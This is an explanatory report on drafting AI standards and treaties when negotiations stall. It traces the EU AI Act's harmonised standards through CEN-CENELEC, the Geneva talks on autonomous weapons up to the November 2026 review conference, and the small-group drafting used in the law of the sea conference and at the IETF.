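# Drafting AI safety standards and treaties when full-membership negotiations have stalled

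## How standards and treaties are drafted, and how drafting stalls

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or recording its faults. A treaty is a binding agreement between states. For most standards and treaties, a plenary, the meeting of a body's full membership, issues a mandate that sets what a negotiating or drafting group may produce and by when. The plenary later accepts or rejects the group's text. A negotiation stalls when it cannot produce an adopted text in the time its members set.

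Work on AI has run late in both standards bodies and intergovernmental talks. The standards meant to support the EU's AI Act were due in August 2025, but by April the responsible bodies expected the work to run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but then scheduled further sessions for 2026.

### A European standard, from request to Official Journal

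The AI Act sets general requirements for certain AI systems, and standards translate them into things an engineer can check. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) recognises three organisations that adopt European standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC do much of their work jointly, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

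The process starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a standardisation request. This mandate lists the standards the Commission wants, ties them to legal requirements and sets a deadline. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act in May 2023, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

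CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) govern the next steps. The technical boards of the two organisations vote on whether to accept the request. Each standard then becomes a separate project, and at least five national members must commit to take part in it. From that point, a "standstill" bars national bodies from publishing their own new standards on the subject without permission, with narrow exceptions. A stalled European project therefore also delays national standards.

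A working group of experts appointed by national bodies writes the draft. The experts sit in a personal capacity, but under the regulations they should know their country's position, so that members are less likely to reject the draft later. The group reports to a technical committee of national delegations, which for AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). When the working group agrees on a draft, the committee's chair judges whether the committee agrees too. If the chair makes every effort to find agreement and cannot, the committee may decide by majority but must record any sustained opposition.

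The draft then goes to public enquiry, a twelve-week period for comments and a vote by the national bodies. According to CEN's guidance in *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each body should gather the views of industry, public authorities and civil society in its country and cast one vote that reflects the balance of those views.

The technical committee must then decide how to resolve every comment. It can delegate this work to a working group but keeps full responsibility for the result. If the members voted yes and the committee accepted no technical changes, it may publish at once. It may also run a second enquiry, but not a third. If the second shows that members still cannot agree, the committee should abandon the project or consider a weaker document, such as a technical specification, which can exist alongside conflicting national standards.

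In other cases the revised text goes to a formal vote, an eight-week yes-or-no ballot of the national bodies. At this stage, even sound technical comments are held for the next edition, apart from rare corrections to prevent a defective standard.

CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026) listed five weeks for editing, eight for translation and twelve for the ballot at enquiry, then five, five and eight weeks for the same steps at the formal vote. That makes 43 weeks of fixed procedure, plus the time needed to write the draft and resolve comments, for which the timetable has no figure. A standard meant to support an EU law goes through an extra assessment at both stages, which may add delay.

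CEN and CENELEC plan to shorten the fixed part through two batches of changes, set out in *Improving the EN Development Process*. The first, planned for the last quarter of 2026, cuts the formal vote to four weeks and runs translation alongside it. The second, planned for early 2027, makes publication straight after a successful enquiry the default, with a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. The committee will have six weeks to choose, and if it doesn't answer, the standard goes to publication.

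A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation gives the standard its legal effect, a presumption of conformity: whoever follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts a product must then show that it falls short. Companies can still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way, but Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of JTC 21, called harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance" in *Generative AI and international standardization*.

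CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect, after citation, to 14 October. This one standard thus took about three years and five months to go from request to citation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported that EU legislators postponed the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly so that the other standards could be in place.

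### How the national bodies' votes count

Approval takes more than a simple majority. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55 per cent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries voting yes have at least 65 per cent of the combined population of all countries that voted. Abstentions are excluded from both calculations. If all 34 members voted, 19 would have to vote yes, and a few populous countries with more than 35 per cent of the combined population could still block the text. CENELEC gives each member's vote a set weight and requires a simple majority of the votes cast plus 71 per cent of the weighted votes. A joint committee such as JTC 21 follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the project.

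When the European Commission has requested a standard, votes on it are counted a second time, including only the members that the regulations call "Blue-type". CEN's *Voting policy* traces this second count to a 2022 EU regulation. If the Blue-type members vote yes, the standard passes even if the full membership votes no. If they vote no and the full membership votes yes, the technical board seeks agreement, and if it finds none, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

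When both counts are positive, every national body must adopt the standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This includes the bodies that voted against it.

### A treaty, from mandate to entry into force

Governments open a treaty process by agreeing on a mandate, and its wording matters a good deal. In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, gave a group of government experts a mandate on autonomous weapons. The group is to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the parties' latest annual meeting. It meets for ten days a year and reports to a review conference, which the parties set for November 2026.

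Draft elements state briefly what a text might define, forbid or require, so that delegations can find out where they agree before arguing over treaty language. Delegations then negotiate these elements into articles. Typically, a chair circulates a draft, delegations propose changes on instructions from their capitals, and the chair revises the draft after each round. Disputed words stay in brackets until one side gives way.

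States settle a treaty's wording when they adopt its text. By default, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the treaty. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many forums choose to adopt texts by consensus.

An adopted treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and only once it enters into force. States usually consent by signing and later ratifying, and ratification often requires a vote in the national parliament. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its text, most often a minimum number of ratifications. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for instance, enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to be bound.

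The two procedures treat a hold-out, a member that refuses a text most others would accept, in nearly opposite ways. A national standards body may have to adopt a standard it voted against. A state can decline to ratify a treaty it dislikes, and where the forum works by consensus, it can also block the others from adopting the text there.

### Two meanings of consensus

Treaty forums and standards bodies both work by consensus, but in a treaty forum this means adopting a text without a vote, while in a standards body it describes how far the interested parties agree. Members of a standards body still vote on the text, and CEN measures consensus among its members by counting their votes at the enquiry and again at the formal vote. Standards bodies use ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international vocabulary of standardisation, which defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition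 to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN defines unanimity separately, as the absence of negative votes. A lone objector therefore does not necessarily defeat consensus. In a technical committee, the chair judges whether the opposition is sustained, whether the issue is substantial and whether the party behind it is important.

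The chair has no numerical threshold for sending a draft to the vote. Hallensleben wrote that work on a draft continues until most stakeholders can agree, and that people in the field generally take "most" to mean close to unanimity. This explains how a body whose rules allow a majority vote can still spend years looking for agreement.

In treaty forums, consensus means that no state formally objects, which is how the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines the word for one of the bodies it created. A delegation that dislikes a text can say so on the record and still let it pass. It can also block the text by objecting, and nobody has the authority to dismiss the objection as minor or the country as too small to count. The autonomous weapons group must do its work and adopt its report by consensus, and its mandate does not provide for a majority vote if consensus fails.

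### Three kinds of stall

Members may all want a text but disagree about its content. The Joint Research Centre found that, by October 2024, members of JTC 21 had often struggled to agree on which new projects the AI Act required and what each should cover, and these early disagreements caused delays. Disagreements about scope are hard to settle by compromise. For example, existing international standards on AI risk tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the system, while the AI Act addresses harm to individuals, and changing a few words in a standard written for the first aim will not make it serve the second.

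Members may also disagree about whether to negotiate at all. For example, the group with the autonomous weapons mandate was told not to prejudge the nature of an instrument, so it has no instruction to write a treaty. States that want a ban and states that want no new law can both accept such a mandate because it leaves open whether to make new law.

Drafting can also stall because of a backlog, when the body has too many comments and too few people to turn them into text. Hallensleben counted more than 140 experts in JTC 21 working on more than 40 projects, or three to four per project if nobody worked on two. An estimated 1,000 to 2,000 experts in national committees could contribute comments. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the technical board put off new projects outside the Commission's request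 until working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. In October the board asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups.

A drafting group is a small set of people who write or finish a text on behalf of a larger body. It can clear a backlog because the larger body's members already know roughly what they want but lack the time for concentrated work. A few people can sort hundreds of comments, merge duplicates and produce clean wording far more easily than a full committee can. The October groups drew on experts who were already active, so any gain had to come from easier coordination.

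The smaller group may help when the dispute is over content. It can look for a trade across several clauses that no delegation would have offered in open session, or show that two camps mean the same thing by different words. But its text goes back to the plenary, where a member whose real interest the compromise damages can still object. The group can succeed only if there is a deal that every member could accept and that the plenary had failed to find.

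When members disagree about whether to negotiate, those who oppose a treaty can obstruct even a small drafting group, because the group needs a mandate that they have to agree to. They can refuse the mandate, or accept one so open that the group may discuss a treaty but cannot commit anyone to it.

In practice, stalls tend to have more than one of these causes. JTC 21 had disputes over scope in 2024 and a shortage of drafting time in 2025. The disputes very probably made the shortage worse, because the months spent settling what a standard should cover could have gone to writing it.

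### Four answers, and the place of frontier AI

Negotiators can respond to a stall in four broad ways. The full membership can keep negotiating the text until it agrees. It can give the text to a small group that reports back to the plenary for a decision. A public authority can appoint experts to write the text and then adopt it itself. Finally, the members who agree can either outvote the holdouts or leave and conclude the text elsewhere.

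Much of the argument over these answers concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. The harmonised standards that JTC 21 works on concern high-risk systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure.

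The Act has a separate category for the most advanced general-purpose models, those that may pose "systemic risks". Their providers must address dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission's standardisation request leaves out the obligations on general-purpose models, which a voluntary code of practice covers instead. Signing the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. When a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the whole system must meet the high-risk requirements, and the standards are meant to apply to it.

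## Keeping the text with the full membership

When a negotiation stalls, its members can leave the text with the full membership and keep looking for wording that nobody will oppose, accepting that a single objection can hold it up. Governments have worked this way since 2014 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In September 2026 these states adopted by consensus a set of elements for an instrument. In November they gave themselves two more years to write the instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

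### The case for waiting for everyone

A government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes and carry on as before. In arms control, the states most likely to stay out are often the ones that build and use the weapon. Singapore's delegation said in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant autonomous weapons capabilities were not party to it. The meeting is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Japan, India and South Korea also wanted to keep the talks where the major military powers take part.

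On this view, a modest rule that the United States and Russia follow may protect more people than a strict one that only states without such weapons ratify. The hold-outs' consent is worth a long delay and a somewhat weaker rule, because the rule is meant to govern their conduct.

Some defenders of the forum are open to a treaty. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate at the same meeting but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because it feared that parallel forums would deepen divisions between states. India warned against parallel sets of rules.

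A text that everyone has worked on may also be easier to apply. Military and government lawyers who have argued over a phrase know what its drafters meant and are less likely to read it in incompatible ways. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024 to 2026, told the meeting that detailed work on a draft had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technological questions. The US delegation praised the group for agreeing on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, something it said the group had long been unable to do.

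These arguments have limits. Consensus on a text commits nobody to ratify it, and a government may let a text pass because it expects it to change little. To win each hold-out's assent, the other members have to negotiate for longer or accept weaker wording. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that after a review conference in 2021, the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block changes. The case for patience therefore depends heavily on whether the hold-outs will ever accept a rule that limits them.

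### A decade of discussion

The convention's parties took up the subject in 2013, and experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In practice this group is the full membership rather than the small committee its name suggests. It is "open-ended", so every party can attend, propose wording and block a decision.

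By 2019 the parties had a set of guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. At the 2021 review conference they could agree only to recognise those principles and send the subject back to the group, with instructions to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stern reported that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and that the United States preferred a non-binding text.

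The 2023 mandate was more specific because the parties now wanted elements of an instrument. It was also the group's first to run for three years, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands pointed out in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement for consultations requested by the UN General Assembly. In den Bosch could therefore develop one draft over several sessions.

### How the chair moved the text

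A chair in a consensus body cannot outvote or exclude anyone, but can shape the draft, the setting of the talks and the order in which members take up disputes. In den Bosch relied mainly on a rolling text, a chair's draft that he revised after each round of comment. He proposed it during the group's second session of 2024, drawing on states' proposals and the group's earlier work. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version dated 26 November 2024 among the papers for the 2025 sessions. The text had five parts, or "boxes", which by the end of 2025 covered the description of the weapons, the existing law, prohibitions and human control, precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and accountability.

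Delegations commented on one box at a time, and In den Bosch rewrote disputed passages quickly. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, he distributed new versions of three boxes on the Wednesday night of the March 2026 session, and delegations debated two of them over the next two days. With a common draft, delegations have to say which words they cannot accept, and a chair can look for a trade.

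One such trade concerned the description of the weapons. In the December 2025 version, In den Bosch put the word "identify" back beside "select and engage". Some delegations feared that the extra condition would exclude more weapons, so he added a sentence under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, recorded that a few of the observers consulted found this inadequate. Observers here include states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups.

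Agreement on each part was provisional. The group's December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This lets a delegation accept one paragraph without losing its bargaining power over the next, but it also lets any member reopen an earlier compromise on the last night.

Even when the full membership keeps the text, some of the drafting happens in private. In den Bosch held informal consultations, where delegations could try out wording without a public record. He convened five rounds with the parties between June and August 2026, and more on evenings during the formal sessions. Varella noted that the evening consultations in March took place without civil society. In den Bosch consulted observers separately in January and June, but they couldn't watch the states bargain during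 the closed meetings with the parties.

The mandate's neutral wording on legal form perhaps did the most to keep opponents of a treaty in the talks. Portugal relied on that wording in a September 2026 session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), to argue that delegations could be more flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty. France also reminded delegations that they were not negotiating one.

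Support for negotiations grew as the draft developed. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. In August, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the total at 76 states by September, including 70 parties. Those 70 parties were a majority of the membership, but because the forum works by consensus, they could press the others but not adopt anything.

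### The last week of the mandate

The final session opened on 31 August 2026. In den Bosch skipped the usual general statements and told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. The United Nations transcript shows that Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that its agreement would lapse if non-governmental participants "politicised" the work or accused states of anything.

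On Thursday, 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. He had removed a paragraph from the December version which provided that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Some delegations had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair thought "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but did not refuse the text over it.

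The first reactions were encouraging. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the draft more or less as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum it needed and warned that deleting any more substance could jeopardize the whole package. Russia wanted more "fine-tuning", and the United States wanted to check that the draft stated each legal principle accurately. That evening, In den Bosch took the most contested paragraphs, including those on human control, to an informal session and treated them as a single package.

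By Friday evening, wording alone could not settle every dispute, so he read some understandings into the record. He explained that the phrase "is capable of" governed the rest of the paragraph describing the weapons, so a weapon would fall within the description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that a weapon still counts if it chooses its own targets from a category, such as one class of vehicle, but that the case is different when the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation. Colombia later treated these explanations as part of the basis for future work.

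Turkey recorded its own understanding of the text, according to the United Nations transcript. It was ready to join the consensus, but it read "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already had, and it maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. States that wanted a treaty planned to negotiate one based on the same elements. The neutral wording let both sides accept the text while disagreeing about its purpose.

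In den Bosch then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while keeping its official date. Delegates adopted the report early on Saturday, but its formal date is Friday, 4 September. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. The group did reach consensus, but she correctly expected that talks on a binding treaty might not start until after 2026.

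### What consensus did to the wording

Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch. The adopted text does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, also said much of the weakening came in the last hours, in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

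The December 2025 rolling text included the sentence "IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS", where IHL is international humanitarian law and LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems. Once the parties had removed the references to development, this sentence had to change. A provision on development can apply to a defence ministry or a manufacturer years before a weapon enters service, while a provision on use applies mainly to the commander who already has the weapon.

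The second sentence asks states to "Ensure there is context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle of LAWS." The chair, Brazil and the United States described the adopted text as referring to "control and human judgment". The word "human" naturally covers both nouns in the older order but only judgment in the new one, so a state could argue that a machine may exercise some of the control. During the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged delegates to link "human" to both words. The United States had objected to "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The final phrase looks like a compromise between these positions. Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect its call for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's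 life cycle.

The text had lost some provisions before the final week. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) broadly supported the July draft, but pointed out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the chair had dropped an earlier limit on targets. That limit would have confined the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without it, a weapon might strike a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed and then returned. The draft also had no ban on systems that target people. Belgium had warned delegations in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

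Even so, much survived in the agreed text, including a description of the weapons, the need for control and human judgment, and measures for testing, risk reduction and accountability. Brazil regretted that the prohibitions were weaker and that the text no longer clearly ruled out weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Yet Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Human Rights Watch considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations. This is probably the best evidence in favour of consensus here, since the strongest critics of the text still preferred to build on it. It is weaker evidence about the hold-outs. Russia welcomed the report the following week but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions.

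### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference would decide what to do with the elements. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of a similar resolution in 2025. Such votes show where governments stand, but they do not bind the convention's parties or give their experts a mandate.

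Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations. The ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year. According to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument and, like Russia and Israel, rejected binding rules in principle. Other states took positions in between. Germany was willing to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus but did not rule out another mandate, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

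The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and halted before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, and without consensus the parties could not adopt an agenda. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, moved the discussion into closed informal consultations. These had produced no solution after six hours and continued on Tuesday. Russia had attached a similar condition to its cooperation in August, but this time its objection stopped the formal proceedings.

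The procedural disputes also disrupted work unrelated to autonomous weapons. Every five years the parties are supposed to review how well they have carried out the convention's existing protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but this time they could not. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, expressed disappointment about this after the conference. When a forum needs everyone's agreement to proceed, a dispute can block its routine work as well as its contested business.

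Early on Saturday, 21 November, the parties agreed on a mandate. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate".

The successive mandates show how slowly the task has changed:

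| Decision | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions related to the technology |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature |

The word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate. The difference is that the experts are now to produce an instrument.

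Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but stressed that they could still negotiate one. Thöni emphasised that after more than ten years of discussion the parties had agreed to begin work on an international instrument, and to do it within two years.

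The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called the result a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The campaigners are worried partly about delay. In den Bosch had also warned in March that technology could overtake the talks, and that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the parties could not agree, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

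The two readings differ mainly in what they compare the facts with. The decision is clear progress over the earlier mandates, and the United States settled for two years after asking for five. But it falls short of what most states wanted, because no opponent of binding rules has agreed to them, which leaves the main dispute where it was in 2021. The elements show that powerful hold-outs will accept shared descriptions and non-binding guidance if the others give up enough wording, but not yet that patient negotiation can win their consent to a treaty. Governments are due to decide on the instrument's legal form in 2028, and Russia, the United States or Israel could still refuse a binding one under the consensus rule.

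## Handing the text to a small group that reports back

In Geneva, the chair drafted the text but returned to the full membership after every round. A stalled plenary can also let a small group settle disputed points among its own members before anyone else sees the text. The group then reports back, and the plenary decides what to do with the draft. Diplomats have worked this way on the law of the sea and on climate change. Engineers do it routinely at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the committee behind the EU's AI standards turned to small drafting groups in 2025.

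### From appointment to decision

A chair usually chooses the group. *Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998) sets the IETF's rule for "design teams", subgroups that develop a proposal for a particular problem. A team can be a few people talking in a hallway or a formal group of expert volunteers appointed to address a controversial question. The working group's chair or an area director, who oversees several working groups, appoints the formal teams. A team may meet in private and close its membership to stay small.

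The usual criteria for choosing members are expertise and time. In *TEWG Design Team* (2001), Wijnen reported that 27 people had volunteered for a team on traffic engineering, the steering of data through networks. That was too many, so the area directors, technical advisers and working group chairs picked among them. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, later borrowed the idea, and its *CWG IANA Stewardship Transition* defines a "qualified" member as someone with relevant expertise who commits the necessary time. Chairs of treaty conferences also have to balance regions and political camps, because delegations will distrust a text that only their opponents wrote.

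The mandate determines how much the group may change. A narrow mandate covers wording that members have already settled in substance, while a wide one lets the group write new compromises and produce a single negotiating text, which replaces the members' rival proposals as the basis for talks. Even a formally appointed IETF design team can only make proposals. One participant explained in *Re: Curiosity* (2001), an IETF mailing-list thread, that no design team may speak for its working group and that an official team's proposals deserve no more deference than an unofficial team's.

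Members then comment in writing or in a meeting, and the drafters revise the text. Under the IETF guidelines, a document should be available two weeks before the session that discusses it, unless the chair approves an exception. The working group can approve, reject or modify what a design team gives it. A treaty conference has those options and can also send the text back, keep it as a basis for further talks, or merely acknowledge that it exists. In practice, a plenary's freedom depends on how much time it has left and whether it has another usable draft.

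### Why a plenary gives up the first draft

Defenders of the method argue that a large meeting cannot write a text, though it can judge one. Another reply in *Re: Curiosity* (2001) described working groups with hundreds of people on their mailing lists and a couple of hundred in the room, of whom rarely more than a dozen actively contributed to any given document. The writer attributed this to the difficulty of working productively in a large group and denied that the IETF was being exclusive. On this view, appointing a design team mostly formalizes the role of the people who would have written the document anyway.

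A group of 150 delegations can't write an article together, but each delegation can read a finished one and identify any sentence that harms its interests. A common draft also shifts the argument away from governments' own proposals. A government visibly concedes something each time it gives up a line of a proposal it tabled, but it can ask for changes to a chair's text without retreating from a position.

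Critics complain that the people who write first decide what is left to argue over. In the IETF thread *Design Teams (was "v 1.2, IETF material")*, one participant conceded that some people comment irritatingly late, but objected that design teams often present finished documents as a fait accompli, which everyone can review but which are very hard to change. In *Re: Interim (and other) meeting guidelines*, one participant had found that closed teams with a specific purpose tend to work better than the alternatives, while another warned that a chair can use them to coerce the working group into poor decisions.

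These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in either thread offered measurements, but they are compatible. A small group's text is worth having because its clauses fit together as a compromise. That also makes it harder to amend, since a member who asks for a change in one clause may undo a bargain in another.

### The law of the sea, 1973 to 1982

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea set out to write one convention covering territorial waters, fishing, navigation, pollution and deep seabed mining. According to the United Nations record, the conference opened in New York in December 1973, began substantive work in Caracas in the summer of 1974, and met again in Geneva from 17 March to 9 May 1975.

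Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, after which delegations asked the chairmen of the conference's three committees to prepare a single negotiating text. The text was meant to reflect, as far as possible, all the attitudes expressed. Lake doubted that the session had much improved the prospects for a convention, but thought delegates at least had a draft to take home.

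The text was informal. No state had agreed to it, and every state could propose changes. But delegates now had a shared document to work from, which they had lacked in Caracas. The chairmen revised it in 1976, and in 1977 the conference's president worked with them to merge its parts into a composite text.

In 1978 the conference limited the considerable power chairs had to rewrite the common text. Revisions had to come out of the negotiations, and a chair could not introduce one on personal initiative unless support in the plenary showed that it would substantially improve the prospect of consensus. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Chairman of the Third Committee*, the chairman judged that his committee's level of agreement met this test, and the conference then confirmed his assessment. Smaller groups also reported back. United Nations records show that in August 1979 the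 plenary heard from a negotiating group on maritime boundaries and from two groups of legal experts, one on the final clauses and one on disputes over seabed mining.

The last session opened in New York in March 1982. Its programme set aside the first three weeks for unresolved issues (United Nations, *Report of the Chairman of the First Committee*, 1982). On 29 March the president and the committee chairmen reported to the plenary (United Nations, *157th Plenary meeting*, 1982).

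Disagreement over mining prevented consensus. On 30 April the United States asked for a vote, and the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela voted against it, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UN's marine science body. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany were among those that abstained. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N.* (1982) reported that delegates had hoped for consensus, and that Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, was "surprised and disappointed" by the US decision.

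The convention took effect on 14 November 1994 and by July 2008 bound 154 states and the European Community, according to the United Nations. Shortly before it took effect, governments negotiated a separate agreement that rewrote much of the mining regime to meet the industrialised countries' objections. The United States has never ratified the convention.

The chairmen had been asked to give a deadlocked conference something to work on, and their single text did that. The result ran to more than 400 articles, counting the annexes. But the text did not win the US government's support for the mining rules, and the vote came seven years after the first draft.

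### The IETF's fallbacks

The IETF works by "rough consensus", which a chair can declare over an objection. Nottingham and Resnick (2026) explain in *Making Decisions in the IETF*, a draft that sets out existing practice, that the group must hear, understand and address the objection but need not accommodate it. They reject voting because the IETF has no membership, so anyone could take part and pack a ballot.

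Sometimes two proposals are about equally good, each side has products to protect, and no amount of discussion helps. *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (Hardie, 2004), also known as RFC 3929, proposed four fallbacks for such cases.

| Method | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| External review team | Five volunteers from outside the working group, drawn by lot if more come forward | Each ranks the proposals, and an instant-runoff count finds the winner |
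| Mixed review team | One representative of each proposal, five outsiders, and a chair named by the IETF's steering group | The same ranking and count |
| Short straw | One volunteer from the working group, drawn by lot | That person names the winning proposal |
| Random assignment | The registry that manages internet numbers and names | It draws one option at random |

The outsiders must not have posted to the working group's mailing list in the previous twelve months. Both kinds of team have a month to deliberate, which any member can extend by two weeks. They hold their group discussions on a public mailing list. In an instant-runoff count, the least popular option drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, until one option has a majority. Except in extraordinary cases, random assignment is only for choices with no technical content.

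A group must meet strict conditions before it can use a fallback. It must agree that it has to make a decision, and agree on whether it must pick a single proposal. Each option must exist as a written draft. The chairs must have already called for consensus, and the call must have raised no new technical points. The group must then reach rough consensus on using a fallback. If it agrees to leave the normal process but can't agree on which method to use, it gets an external review team.

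Some readers of Hardie's proposal pointed out that a group unable to agree on technology may be equally unable to agree on procedure. Hardie agreed that this was a valid concern. He thought the methods would mainly help people back away from entrenched positions, because they would now be choosing between a result and failure. Participants would also give up more than they do with a design team. They can appeal the outcome, but their earlier agreement to use the method counts as the group's consensus on the technical question.

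The IETF had improvised similar methods before 2004. It used a special procedure to choose between candidate protocols for checking users' identity and access rights, and a random draw to pick the prefix that marks domain names in non-Latin scripts. Since then, no working group seems to have followed any of the four methods to the end.

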